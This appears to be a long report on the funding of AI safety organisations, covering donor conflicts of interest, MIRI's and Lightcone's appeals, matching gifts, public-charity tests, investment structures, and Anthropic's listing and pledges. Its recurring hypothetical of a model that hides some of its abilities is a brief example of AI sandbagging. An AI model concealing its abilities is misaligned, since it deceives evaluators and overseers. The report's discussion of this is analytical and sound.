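Research updates are harmless if patrons read them when everyone else does. But a patron who owns shares in an AI company could profit from learning six weeks early that the company's newest model hides some of its abilities. He could also object to the finding while the director still had time to soften it. Private briefings create the same problems if they cover unpublished results.

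A named programme commits Millrace to a topic. If two years of work suggested the topic was a dead end, the director would have to tell a million-dollar donor that she was closing the programme named after him. An advisory seat gives the patron regular chances to argue for or against topics, and he may be persuasive even without a vote. At the NeoRenaissance Institute, $1 million would be a tenth of the founding round.

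Millrace has good reasons to keep patrons close to its work. A donor who understands the research may keep giving through a bad year, and some donors know a great deal about AI. Millrace could get most of these benefits by briefing patrons on published work and choosing its advisers without considering their donations. This would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it, because a patron who gives $1 million and receives only a T-shirt can still decide not to give again.

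### What public appeals raise

In December 2025 MIRI held its first public fundraiser in six years. Its $6 million target consisted of $4.4 million from donors and a $1.6 million match from SFF. About 350 people gave $1.8 million, which with the match brought MIRI to 57% of its target. Two much larger gifts followed early in 2026, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

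| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| About 350 donors to the appeal | $1.8m | 11% |
| SFF match | $1.6m | 10% |
| One anonymous donor | $2.9m | 18% |
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10.0m | 61% |
| **Total** | **$16.3m** | |

The anonymous donor gave the $2.9 million to meet the fundraiser's target, which was more than everyone who had answered the appeal gave combined. MIRI had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money, but these two gifts and the appeal roughly tripled its reserves.

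Ten years earlier, MIRI's summer appeal had raised $631,957 from 263 donors, according to a post on the EA Forum. The 2025 appeal raised nearly three times as much from about a third more people, so the average gift rose from about $2,400 to about $5,100. Around 50 of these donors gave roughly $5,000 or more, so many were not small donors in the ordinary sense. Some people who answer appeals like this also work at AI companies, which raises a separate conflict of interest.

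Lightcone depended much more on its appeal. Several institutions had stopped or cut back their support, which Lightcone attributed to political and institutional constraints rather than doubts about its work. SFF still recommended grants to it, but around half of SFF's evaluators have typically had to recuse themselves because of friendships with Lightcone's staff. Lightcone said it needed about $2 million to carry on as before and would probably close if it raised less than $1.4 million. By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155, about $57,000 above that minimum, though this may leave out gifts made by other routes.

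Other groups appeal for money to grow. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* sought $3.9 million for new research on subjects such as AI-enabled coups, although the group already had enough to run its existing programme until mid-December 2026. The Center on Long-Term Risk asked for $400,000 to expand and to keep a year's reserves. If these appeals fall short, the groups can hire fewer people, whereas Lightcone would have had to start selling its campus.

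Small donors to pooled funds supply even less of the total. Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund collected $1.5 million in 2025, about 2% of the more than $75 million that Longview directed that year, according to Manifund. When the fund closes, its 2,171 donors will have to find another fund or choose organisations themselves.

### When a match brings in new money

Under MIRI's match, SFF promised a dollar for each dollar that other donors gave, up to $1.6 million. Lightcone's match was 12.5 cents per dollar, on up to $2.6 million of gifts. Lightcone had applied for 25 cents, but Tallinn is holding back half of what SFF recommends for Lightcone, to recover part of the money he advanced for Lightcone's settlement with the bankrupt exchange FTX.

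A match can add money by persuading donors to give more, or by getting the matching funder to give money it would otherwise have kept. MIRI's match seems to have been its entire SFF grant for 2025. SFF recommended $1,607,000 that year, and one of MIRI's published totals exceeds its donors' gifts by exactly that amount. If those donors had given less, MIRI could have lost some of the grant, but SFF could then have given that money to another AI safety group. Each $1,000 of matching money that a donor unlocked for MIRI may therefore have moved within the field without adding to the field's total.

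The effect of a single gift also depends on what everyone else gives. Suppose a match is capped at $1.6 million and other people have given $1.5 million by the deadline. A further $150,000 would bring in only $100,000 of matching money, and if the others had already given $1.6 million, it would bring in none. MIRI's donors gave about $200,000 more than the cap. In hindsight, almost any one of them could have given nothing without reducing the match, though they couldn't have known this when they gave. MIRI's first count, in January, was only just over $1.6 million.

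MIRI says a late surge in donations secured the full match. Donors gave about $1.29 million from 25 December onwards, including $582,427 on the last day of the year. But Americans must give by 31 December to deduct a gift on that year's taxes, so many of them might have given then without the match. MIRI also reached the cap on an earlier match, worth $300,000, in the last week of December (MIRI, 2017). MIRI could measure a match's effect by telling a random half of its mailing list about it and comparing what the two halves gave.

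Large donors also set conditions like this for each other. Tallinn offered Lightcone Commons $10 million for its first round if other funders supplied another $10 million. The tentative list at launch, reproduced by Manifund, showed roughly $14 million from the others. On those figures, Moskovitz, with about $5 million, was the only funder whose withdrawal alone would have brought that total below $10 million.

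### Why a charity with one large donor needs small ones

American charities have a legal reason to seek small gifts, even when a large donor is willing to pay for everything. To stay a public charity, a group normally has to get at least a third of its support from the public, and each private donor's gifts count towards that third only up to 2% of total support. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) measures support over the current year and the previous four, and treats a married couple as one donor.

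Suppose a charity receives $10 million over five years, of which $8 million comes from one person:

1. The 2% limit is $200,000, so only $200,000 of the large donor's $8 million counts as public support.
2. The other $2 million comes from people who each gave less than $200,000, so all of it counts.
3. Public support is therefore $2.2 million, or 22% of the total, and the charity fails the one-third test.

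Splitting the large gift between two donors would barely help. If each had given $4 million, public support would be $2.4 million, or 24%. With one large donor, the charity could pass the test by raising another $1.65 million in small gifts. It would also have passed if that donor had given about $3.6 million less.

A charity that gets at least 10% of its support from the public can still qualify if it shows that it is organised to keep attracting public support. The IRS also considers other facts, such as whether the board represents the public. The charity in the example could qualify at 22%, and a regular public appeal would help its case even if it raised little. Millrace is in the same position, because one donor supplies $2.4 million of its $3 million budget.

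A charity that fails both tests for long enough becomes a private foundation. It then pays tax on its investment income, faces strict limits on dealings with its main donors, and can do almost no lobbying. The lobbying restriction would especially harm a group that works on AI policy.

A charity can pass the public support test while still depending on a billionaire, so passing does not show that power is spread among its donors. If a charity has one large donor, each dollar from small donors lets it take about $2.19 from the large one and still pass. The large donor can therefore supply more than two-thirds of the money.

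### Do small donors make a charity independent?

The usual argument that no single small donor can threaten an organisation holds for MIRI's 350 donors, who gave an average of about 0.03% each of the $16.3 million. But together they gave only 11% of it, and they could not have replaced Moskovitz's $10 million. MIRI can risk offending him for the next few years mainly because it already has the money.

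Lightcone is better evidence for the argument. It lost much of its institutional funding, and donations from individuals kept it open. It also takes a fairly adversarial stance towards AI companies. But its supporters include people who gave $50,000 or more, so its independence depends partly on wealthy individuals. Wealthy donors can also all lose money at once. MIRI has historically received more from cryptocurrency holders when prices were high, and it thinks weak prices in late 2025 may have reduced what its appeal raised.

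An organisation that raises money from the public by warning about AI also has a financial reason to keep donors alarmed. MIRI (2025), for example, told potential donors that it had moved from technical research to "raising an alarm" about the race to build superintelligent AI. This pressure is a bigger problem for a research group like Millrace than for a campaign group, whose donors know its position. If Millrace's supporters gave because they feared AI, a reassuring result might reduce their donations. Small donors are also less able than a large donor to ask for the data and check whether the alarm is justified.

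The evidence that alarm brings in money is weak. MIRI's appeal drew 195 new donors, which fits with its public warnings having attracted people. But they gave only 38% of the money, an average of about $3,500 each, compared with about $7,200 from returning donors. AI had also become far more prominent since MIRI's previous appeal, in 2019, so some of the new donors might have given whatever MIRI said.

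*AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) describes grassroots campaigns to slow AI down as very underfunded compared with the rest of the field. Gates founded such a group and was asking readers for money, but the complaint is plausible because these groups compete with organisations that receive tens of millions of dollars from a single funder. If it is right, alarming messages do not reliably raise money. Some small donors also want something other than agreement. One Lightcone donor wrote that they would rather support "something which honestly disagrees with me" than something that panders.

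Small gifts may have some value as a signal. FAR AI tells potential donors that even a small gift shows its partners that people care enough about AI safety to spend their own money on it. Having several hundred donors shows that a group has support beyond one foundation, but it is a poor measure of how freely the group can act. A more useful measure is how much of the work could continue if the largest donor left. Without its largest donor, Millrace would have $600,000 a year, enough for two or three of its twelve staff, regardless of how many people gave that money.

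## How do pre-seed investors fund safety companies and public-interest labs?

Millrace's founders could also register a company and sell part of it to an investor. Pre-seed investment is the first outside money a new company takes, usually before it has a product or revenue. The investor hopes to make a profit, so the founders need a plan for making the company valuable as well as a research plan.

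### Why some founders choose a company

A charity cannot give its staff shares, and a higher salary doesn't offer the same chance of a large payout. This makes it harder for charities to compete with AI companies for engineers. For example, someone who owns 1% of a start-up could make more than $1 million if it sold for $200 million, even after later investors had reduced her stake.

Companies can also raise more than most charities. Goodfire, a San Francisco company that studies how AI models work internally, raised a $7 million seed round, followed by rounds of $50 million and $150 million. The $207 million total is more than three times what SFF recommended for 114 organisations in its 2026 main round.

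Founders often expect investors to be faster than donors, too. In the winter of 2024–25, Catalyze Impact ran a London programme for eleven new AI safety organisations. One founder told Catalyze Impact that he had chosen to form a company because "it will allow us to quickly scale our impact". Since then, some donors have sped up. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. A typical Coefficient grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. A well-connected founder may save little time by going to investors, but one who would otherwise wait months for SFF might still save time.

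At least three of Catalyze's eleven groups were companies, and three more leaned towards being nonprofits but were open to becoming companies. The founder who wanted to scale quickly was willing to take donations as well as investments. The groups were looking for anywhere from $50,000 for tests of AI agents that run for days to $2 million for tamper-proof boxes around AI hardware. The hardware company had already received support from SFF and Entrepreneurs First, a start-up investor.

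A company can also grow by selling its work. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, cited fast-growing demand for its research and evaluations when it announced it was becoming a company.

### What a pre-seed investor buys

Pre-seed investors commonly use a simple agreement for future equity, or SAFE. The investor pays now and receives shares later, usually when the company first sells shares at an agreed price. Unlike a loan, a SAFE has no interest and no repayment date. Its main term is the valuation cap, the highest company value at which the investor's money can turn into shares.

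Suppose an investor puts $1 million into Millrace with a "post-money" cap of $10 million, which means that the $10 million includes the money raised through SAFEs:

1. The investor's $1 million buys 10% of the company.
2. Later investors buy new shares amounting to 20% of the company. Everyone else's stake shrinks by a fifth, so the first investor now has 8%.
3. Another company buys Millrace for $200 million, and the first investor receives $16 million.

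If the later investors had valued Millrace below the cap, the first investor would have got his shares at their lower price and owned more than 10% at the first step. Raising more money through SAFEs mainly dilutes the founders' share. If Millrace had taken another $1 million on the same terms, the first investor would still have had 10% before the later round, but the founders' share would have fallen from 90% to 80%.

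The investor hopes for a return of 16 times his original investment because many start-ups fail. If he put $1 million into each of ten companies for an 8% stake, and nine of them became worthless, the tenth would have to sell for $125 million just to return his $10 million. If Millrace became a useful, stable business worth $12.5 million, his 8% would be worth only the $1 million he had paid. A donor might be delighted with that result, but the investor has a reason to want a riskier plan that could make the company much larger.

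A SAFE normally gives the investor no vote until it converts into shares. In the first year, the investor's influence comes mostly from advice, introductions and the founders' need to raise another round.

### What public benefit status requires

The directors of a public benefit corporation balance its stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Under Delaware law, they also weigh the interests of people the company materially affects. They do not have to put the public benefit first or meet a target for it. A court will generally accept their decision if they were informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgement could have approved it.

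Suppose Millrace's charter names research on AI deception, but the directors close the research team because monitoring software earns more. They could argue that the software will protect more people. Shareholders normally need to own at least 2% of the shares between them to challenge this balance in court. The investor with 8% could sue alone, but he may be happy with the decision. An engineer with 0.5% would need other shareholders to join the suit, and a government that relied on the research could not sue to enforce the balance.

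Under Delaware law, owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in decisions about the public benefit. It would under the definition used in medicine, because the shares could sway the director's judgement. Shareholders can also drop the company's public benefit status by a vote of a majority of the shares, unless the charter requires more.

Becoming a public benefit corporation can remove limits on profit. OpenAI's earlier structure capped Microsoft's profits at 100 times its initial investment, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*. *The OpenAI Governance Transition* describes that structure as somewhat arcane and says it seemed to make investors nervous. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025) reports that OpenAI meant its new structure to be more appealing to investors.

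### Who funds new safety organisations

Some early-stage funders make only grants, some make only investments, and others do both. The table shows what several of them offer, mostly according to Manifund. The Catalyze figures come from Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Seed Funding Network* (December 2024).

| Funder or programme | What it offers |
|---|---|
| Catalyze's donor circle | About $50,000–300,000 for new nonprofits |
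| Catalyze's investor network | Investments by people and funds able to invest at least $20,000 a year |
| BlueDot Impact's Seed Grants | $20,000–200,000 over 6–12 months, sometimes to companies |
| BlueDot Impact's Incubator Week | Up to $200,000 for founders whose pitch it backs |
| Fulcrum, run by BlueDot and Entrepreneurs First | Possible grants, fellowships and investments; no published amounts |
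| Halcyon Futures | Grants of up to $3 million; investments of up to $5 million, sometimes much more |
| Project Tailwind, pre-seed | $200,000–2 million |
| Project Tailwind, seed | $2–20 million |
| Project Tailwind, scale | $20–200 million or more |

Members of Catalyze's donor circle must be able to give at least $15,000 a year. They can choose among three to six proposals in each round or leave the decision to a specialist. Neither of Catalyze's networks requires its members to pay for anything.

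Several other investors specialise in this area. Seldon runs an accelerator, a short support programme for start-ups, and the Safe AI Fund combines investment with mentoring. Macroscopic invests in companies and makes grants, but it finds most grantees itself and doesn't answer most proposals. Jaan Tallinn, who funds much of SFF's grantmaking, also founded Metaplanet, which invests in technology companies and makes some grants.

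*Project Tailwind* (2026), Coefficient Giving's call for founders, uses investors' terms for three sizes of funding, but Coefficient still gives money mainly through grants, so a founder who gets "pre-seed" funding may not have to give up any shares. Coefficient publishes a list of projects it would like to fund, which probably influences both what founders propose and which proposals succeed. It thinks many people at frontier AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. It also expects more philanthropic money to reach the field, and wants organisations to have time to hire and plan before it does.

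The success figures these programmes publish are mostly about money. Halcyon counts 30 new organisations and companies and $500 million of follow-on funding, while BlueDot says the 50 people who have been through its Incubator Week have raised more than $10 million elsewhere. These figures suggest that the programmes choose or train founders who can raise money. They don't show whether those founders have made AI safer, which would take longer to find out and be much harder to measure.

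Catalyze told potential investors that the market for tools to check and govern AI would reach $276 billion by 2030. The forecast appears to come from a report by Juniper Ventures, which invests in companies that make these tools and later backed Goodfire. Juniper may know the market well, but it also benefits if other investors believe the forecast.

### When a charitable foundation invests

American private foundations can support companies through program-related investments, which include loans and purchases of shares. The main purpose must be charitable, and the foundation cannot use the investment to lobby or influence elections. The investment may make a profit, but profit cannot be a significant reason for making it.

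These investments count towards the 5% that a private foundation must distribute each year, according to Nutter's *The Real Impact (Fall 2026)* (2026). A foundation that had to distribute $10 million could, for example, invest $1 million in Millrace and give away the other $9 million. If it later got the $1 million back, it would have to distribute that amount again.

A program-related investment can also be useful to a nonprofit. *A grant isn't always the right tool* (Anderson and Brown, 2026) describes a mental health charity that gets paid under a government contract only after it has done the work. A low-interest loan from a foundation could cover its costs until then, and once the charity repaid it, the foundation could lend the money again. An AI safety group with a government research contract might have the same problem. Fewer than 1% of private foundations make such investments in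 any given year, partly because many assume they need specialist lawyers and a lot of paperwork. Anderson and Brown found this assumption largely wrong.

The Gates Foundation uses a wider range of tools. Its *Investment Approach* explains that, as well as buying shares and lending, the foundation offers suppliers volume guarantees, which help them bring new health products to market. A similar guarantee for AI safety could provide Millrace with a minimum number of paid tests each year. Millrace could then afford to lose an AI company as a customer, although it would depend more on the foundation.

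Charitable investors have to decide how much profit to give up. An article in Stanford Social Innovation Review about companies in poor countries argues that investing for social benefit should mean accepting a lower expected return. It also objects that funders who take risks with grants are often cautious about investing in companies. In AI safety, the argument is strongest for companies that commercial investors have turned down. A foundation that bought Goodfire shares on the same terms as a venture capital firm would probably take another investor's place, and would find it harder to show that its purpose was charitable.

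### Goodfire, Apollo Research and Luthien

The AI company Anthropic invested in Goodfire's $50 million Series A, which Menlo Ventures led less than a year after Goodfire was founded, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Anthropic also backs the Anthology Fund, whose five investment areas include trust and safety tools.

An AI company has good reason to invest in this research, because understanding models better could make its own products safer. But Goodfire would have a conflict of interest if it discovered a serious flaw in one of Anthropic's models, since publishing the flaw could hurt a shareholder. If it found the flaw in an OpenAI model instead, readers might wonder whether it was helping Anthropic against a competitor. These conflicts would be more serious if Anthropic owned a large share of Goodfire or had a say in what Goodfire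 publishes.

SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reported that Goodfire raised $150 million in its next round, in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, the new investors bought 12% of the company. They include Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. His foundation, Schmidt Sciences, also pays for AI safety research, and that research could make his Goodfire shares more valuable, even if nobody chose it for that reason.

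Goodfire will presumably need large sales to justify such a valuation. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* presents the company's research as a way to edit models as well as understand them. Editing could help remove dangerous behaviour, but customers may pay just as readily for edits that make a model more useful or persuasive. A finding that the editing methods are unreliable would be valuable to other researchers but would hurt sales.

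Apollo Research started in 2023 with donations from Coefficient Giving and others. In January 2026 it announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation. It said it would invest more in research, evaluations and governance, and set up a separate team to build safety products.

Apollo Research now offers Watcher, a product that monitors AI coding agents for dangerous behaviour. Selling it to businesses that use these agents could make Apollo less dependent on the companies that build them. However, it also gives Apollo a reason to exaggerate the dangers, because an alarming result from its researchers could increase demand for Watcher. Keeping the product team separate from the researchers should limit pressure from salespeople, but the researchers may still benefit if the company grows. Apollo has added governance rules to protect its mission, and it publishes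 its norms on conflicts of interest.

Luthien builds software to contain AI systems that may be acting against their users. When it took part in Catalyze's programme, it was a nonprofit seeking $500,000 and already had a grant from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. It is now becoming a public benefit corporation. Luthien describes a charter that allows an outside body to elect a director to guard the mission, but it has postponed the appointment and set no deadline. The founders' shares carry seven votes each. If all other shares carry one, the founders will keep a majority of votes as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. That majority would protect the mission from investors, provided the founders stay committed to it.

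Another risk when a charity becomes a company is that donations end up enriching the new shareholders. A charity generally has to receive fair value for anything it transfers, and OpenAI's nonprofit was due to receive a stake worth roughly $130 billion when OpenAI restructured. Luthien says it had no intellectual property to transfer, because its founders had assigned theirs directly to the company.

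### How shares can increase the pressure

A safety company's biggest customers may be the companies whose models it checks. Suppose Millrace has $5 million of annual revenue, including $3 million from the AI company whose model hides some of its abilities. If investors value Millrace at ten times its revenue, losing that customer would reduce its value from $50 million to $20 million. The first investor's 8% stake would fall in value by $2.4 million, and the founders would probably lose much more. A charity that lost a $3 million donor would have the same budget shortfall, but its director would not lose personal wealth.

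Payment for evaluations can create some of this pressure even without investors. Shares increase it because their price depends on the income people expect for years ahead. Shares can also give researchers a reason to change what they study. If Millrace's software makes money and its work on hidden abilities doesn't, the next investor may ask why it still has a research team.

Funders can also use their terms to protect their own businesses. Mercor, which supplies AI companies with training data, has committed $5 million to safety research and allows public benefit corporations to apply. It excludes start-ups that sell AI training data, which would be its competitors. A company can reasonably refuse to fund its rivals, but the rule excludes applicants for a reason unrelated to safety.

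### Why Coefficient Giving gives its shares away

A donor who invests in safety companies may also pay for campaigns that would make those companies more valuable. Suppose Coefficient owned 10% of a firm that tests AI models and funded a group campaigning for a law to make such tests compulsory. If the law raised the firm's value from $100 million to $500 million, Coefficient's stake would gain $40 million. The law might still be a good idea, but its opponents would have an obvious reason to question the campaign.

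On 22 October 2026, Coefficient announced a policy to deal with this problem. By default, neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, will keep shares in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies that Coefficient funds. Coefficient will immediately donate the shares to a charity that buys mosquito nets. The aim is to keep its work on AI policy "credibly independent", according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Coefficient still wants to invest because some important safety work happens at companies, and because donating the shares gives charity some of the value that Coefficient helps to create.

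The policy applies "by default", so exceptions are possible, though Manifund lists none in its account of it. Coefficient expects to make several of these investments over the coming years, and expects them to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027, so some must be far larger than a normal pre-seed investment. The policy covers shares that Coefficient receives by investing, but not stakes in AI companies that its donors may already own.

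Giving the shares away removes the direct financial interest, but an indirect one could remain. Coefficient has supported the Against Malaria Foundation for 15 years. If the foundation received $40 million from selling shares, Coefficient could cut its own grants to the foundation by the same amount and spend the money elsewhere. It may well not, because the foundation says it could use another $4–5 billion over six years. Coefficient could make the separation clearer by promising not to reduce its malaria grants when the shares pay out.

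The policy may also mean that Coefficient gives up a shareholder's right to sue if a safety company abandons its mission. That right would pass to a malaria charity, which has no expertise in AI and needs money for bed nets. Coefficient might avoid this problem by writing safety conditions into its investment contracts.

### Are customers better judges than donors?

Investors argue that customers hold researchers to account better than donors do. Donors read reports and talk to staff, but they seldom use the results. A business that installs monitoring software soon learns whether it catches mistakes or raises too many false alarms, and can cancel if it disappoints. In Goodfire's seed announcement, Nick Cammarata, an interpretability researcher formerly at OpenAI, said there was a critical gap between frontier research and practical use. Paying customers give a company a strong reason to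 close that gap.

Customers could also make an organisation more independent. As a charity, Millrace gets 80% of its $3 million budget from one donor. It could raise the same amount from 60 customers paying $50,000 a year each, and no single customer could threaten it.

This argument works best when the customer suffers from the problem the product is meant to solve. *A cost-effectiveness case for for-profit impact*, which is about economic development, limits its case to companies whose revenue and social benefit are "structurally aligned". Monitoring software for coding agents often meets that condition, because a business has good reason to stop an agent from deleting its data. Research on whether a new model hides dangerous abilities fits less well, because publishing the result could protect millions of people who paid nothing for it, while a paying customer might prefer to keep it private.

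Customers also struggle to judge how well a product protects against rare events. If a monitoring tool reports no sabotage for a year, the customer can't easily tell whether there was none or the tool missed it. A donor can't tell from the company's reports either, but could pay an independent team to stage sabotage and see whether the tool catches it. A customer could pay for the same test, but would have less reason to publish a result that mainly helps other buyers.

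## What happens when the money comes from AI companies or their shareholders?

Several of the largest funders of AI safety work own shares in AI companies, and some AI companies pay for safety research themselves. Either way, a finding that hurts a company can cost the funder money. A donor with $5 billion of Anthropic shares has far more reason to care about such a finding than one with $5,000.

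### Who owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz also invested early and attended board meetings as a non-voting observer. The current value of either holding is hard to establish. A company going public in the United States must name anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of its voting shares, and any shareholder who sells in the offering. Five per cent of Anthropic was worth about $75 billion when it listed, so an investor could own several billion dollars' worth without appearing in its filings.

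Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025, so that they would not profit personally from selling them. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that values the shares in the billions. The couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

In September, Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, made a more specific claim on X. He wrote that the Good Ventures Foundation held the shares, that their value had grown from $500 million early in 2025 to more than $7.7 billion, and that they made up most of its portfolio.

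Tax filings can't yet confirm Bass's claim. The latest filing in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* covers the year to June 2024, before the couple moved their shares, and shows assets of $7.94 billion. If the foundation later received shares that grew to $7.7 billion, and its other assets kept their value, Anthropic would make up about 49% of its portfolio. The claim is therefore possible, but it depends on Good Ventures being the unnamed nonprofit and on Bass's valuation being right. If he used Anthropic's last private share price, the stake would have been worth about $11 billion at the listing price.

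Even a confirmed figure would be weak evidence of how much Coefficient Giving depends on Anthropic. The foundation's filings show about $1.6 billion of charitable payments from 2013 to June 2024, but Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Much of Coefficient's money has probably come through other channels, whose investments are not covered by the foundation's filings.

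The OpenAI Foundation has a larger and better-known stake. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received a stake of about 26%, then worth roughly $130 billion. It also appoints the company's directors, so it is responsible for OpenAI in a way that Moskovitz and Tallinn are not for Anthropic.

Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, about 0.2% of that stake. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", which covers model safety, biological and cyber threats, and AI's effect on young people. Manifund reports that AI safety groups have no way to apply. By November the foundation had not published a list of these grants, so outsiders couldn't check whether it funds anyone who criticises OpenAI.

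### What Anthropic and its staff have promised to give

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at $83 each. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier listing, and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and $87.64 on their third. Because of the listing, several very large promises to charity now have a market value that changes daily.

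The table shows what these promises are worth at $87.64 a share and after an 80% fall. The share counts in the last three rows are press estimates divided by the share price each estimate used.

| Promise | Shares | Value at $87.64 | After an 80% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 847m | $74bn | $15bn |
| Staff pledges | about 240m | $21bn | $4bn |
| Anthropic's match for staff pledges | about 560m | $49bn | $10bn |
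| Co-founders' pledge | about 1,350m | $118bn | $24bn |

Excluding the co-founders' promises, the value of the rest changes by about $1.6 billion for every $1 change in Anthropic's share price. That is nearly as much as the funders in Manifund's list expect to give to AI safety in all of 2026.

Anthropic wholly owns the Public Benefit Fund, which is a limited liability company. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. It might make large donations to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, such as workers who lose out because of AI. The company says it will not use the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations.

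The fund may do little for outside safety organisations. Anthropic says it keeps its own safety research inside the company because that work also has commercial value, and its main example of a possible use for the fund is helping with AI's effect on jobs. It has not said when the fund will start paying out, but has promised more details about who will run it.

The fund can also grow faster than Anthropic. For every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, the board may add another 2% of the shares. Canelakes reports that the baseline is the $83 listing price, so the first increase could come at $124.50. At that price the original 5% would be worth about $105 billion and the extra 2% about $42 billion. The fund's value would more than double while the share price rose by half, which gives any charity hoping for its money a strong reason to want Anthropic to do well.

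Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares. Before the listing, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued their combined holdings at about $99 billion. At the listing price, the pledged shares alone were worth $112 billion. In its filing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided who will receive the money or when.

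Staff pledges are smaller but may reach charities sooner. About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each share pledged by newer staff. Pledges and matches average roughly $26 million per participant at $87.64 a share, though early employees probably account for much of the total. The match also has a cost for Anthropic's other shareholders, and the company has reported a large non-cash expense for it, according to Weinberg in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

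Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, forecast in September that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan reports that Berger called this a modelled projection that depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated the increase at $37 billion a year or more. If 5% of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive an extra $2 billion a year and roughly double in size.

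There are good reasons to expect less money, at least at first. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027. Some of the shares will go into donor-advised funds, which give the donor an immediate tax deduction but don't have to pay anything out in a given year. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have managed to "empty the safe". Donors may also prefer other causes, and global health and animal charities were already preparing for Anthropic money before the listing.

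Some people think the company gives mainly to protect its reputation. *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* (Pillai, 2026) argues that AI companies expect to put many people out of work and are trying to soften the resentment. In a reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, Dario Amodei instead listed the fund among costly things Anthropic had done for safety (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Both could be right, since an expensive gift can also improve a company's image. But calling the fund a safety measure seems premature when Anthropic hasn't said that any of it will pay for safety work.

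The prospect of this money can create a conflict of interest before anyone receives it. Suppose two Anthropic engineers tell Millrace's director that they hope to give $5 million in the spring. In February, Millrace finds that Anthropic's newest model hides some of its abilities. The engineers might admire the director for publishing the finding at once, but she would still have reason to worry that their reaction could put the donation at risk. The Astralis Foundation avoids this problem by taking no money from major AI companies or their employees. That rule doesn't mention outside shareholders, who can have the same financial interest.

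### What the listing lets shareholders do

Before the listing, a donor with Anthropic shares could sell them only in occasional private deals. Most holders now have to wait up to 180 days, after which they can sell on any trading day. A nonprofit with half its money in Anthropic could then diversify, so if it still holds that much at the end of 2027, it will have chosen to. Diversifying would make its grant budget safer and weaken its conflict of interest.

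These shares carry little power, which weakens the argument that owners who care about safety should keep them to influence the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the co-founders have 50.1% of the shareholder votes on most matters through a special share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. An outside investor with less than 1% of the company could probably achieve more by criticising it in public than by voting.

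Some donors defend owning AI shares with a different argument, which they call mission hedging. If AI companies grow very fast, the dangers may grow too, and a donor who owns AI shares will have more money when safety work is most needed. This depends on share prices and risks rising together. If an AI system caused a disaster and investors sold their shares, the donor would have less money just as demand for safety research rose.

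### Research money from the companies themselves

AI companies have also pooled money for outside safety research. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million. Tallinn and Eric Schmidt were among the philanthropists who also contributed. A separate nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, administered the fund at first, which gave the companies less direct control over the choice of grants.

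The UK's Alignment Project puts more distance between AI companies and grantees, because a government institute runs it and OpenAI, Anthropic and other backers share the cost. If Millrace won a grant from the pool, the money wouldn't come from a single company, and OpenAI couldn't cancel the grant over a finding it disliked. The companies could still decline to contribute to the next round. Manifund found no published figures for each backer's contribution, so outsiders can't tell how much funding the project would lose if one of them left.

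Pooling also reduces the pressure to favour a single funder. If Anthropic alone paid Millrace to test rival companies' models, a harsh result would benefit Anthropic. With several rivals paying into one pool, favouring one company would annoy the others. But pooling doesn't protect against interests the companies share. They might all prefer research on making models safer to research on whether governments should stop them from training larger ones.

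Companies pay for advocacy too. In 2026, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. That is roughly the size of the whole Alignment Project pool. Anthropic would have to obey the laws the group campaigns for, so it has an interest in which safeguards the group chooses. For example, a rule that Anthropic already meets would cost it little and might burden a competitor.

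### What a fall in AI shares would do to grants

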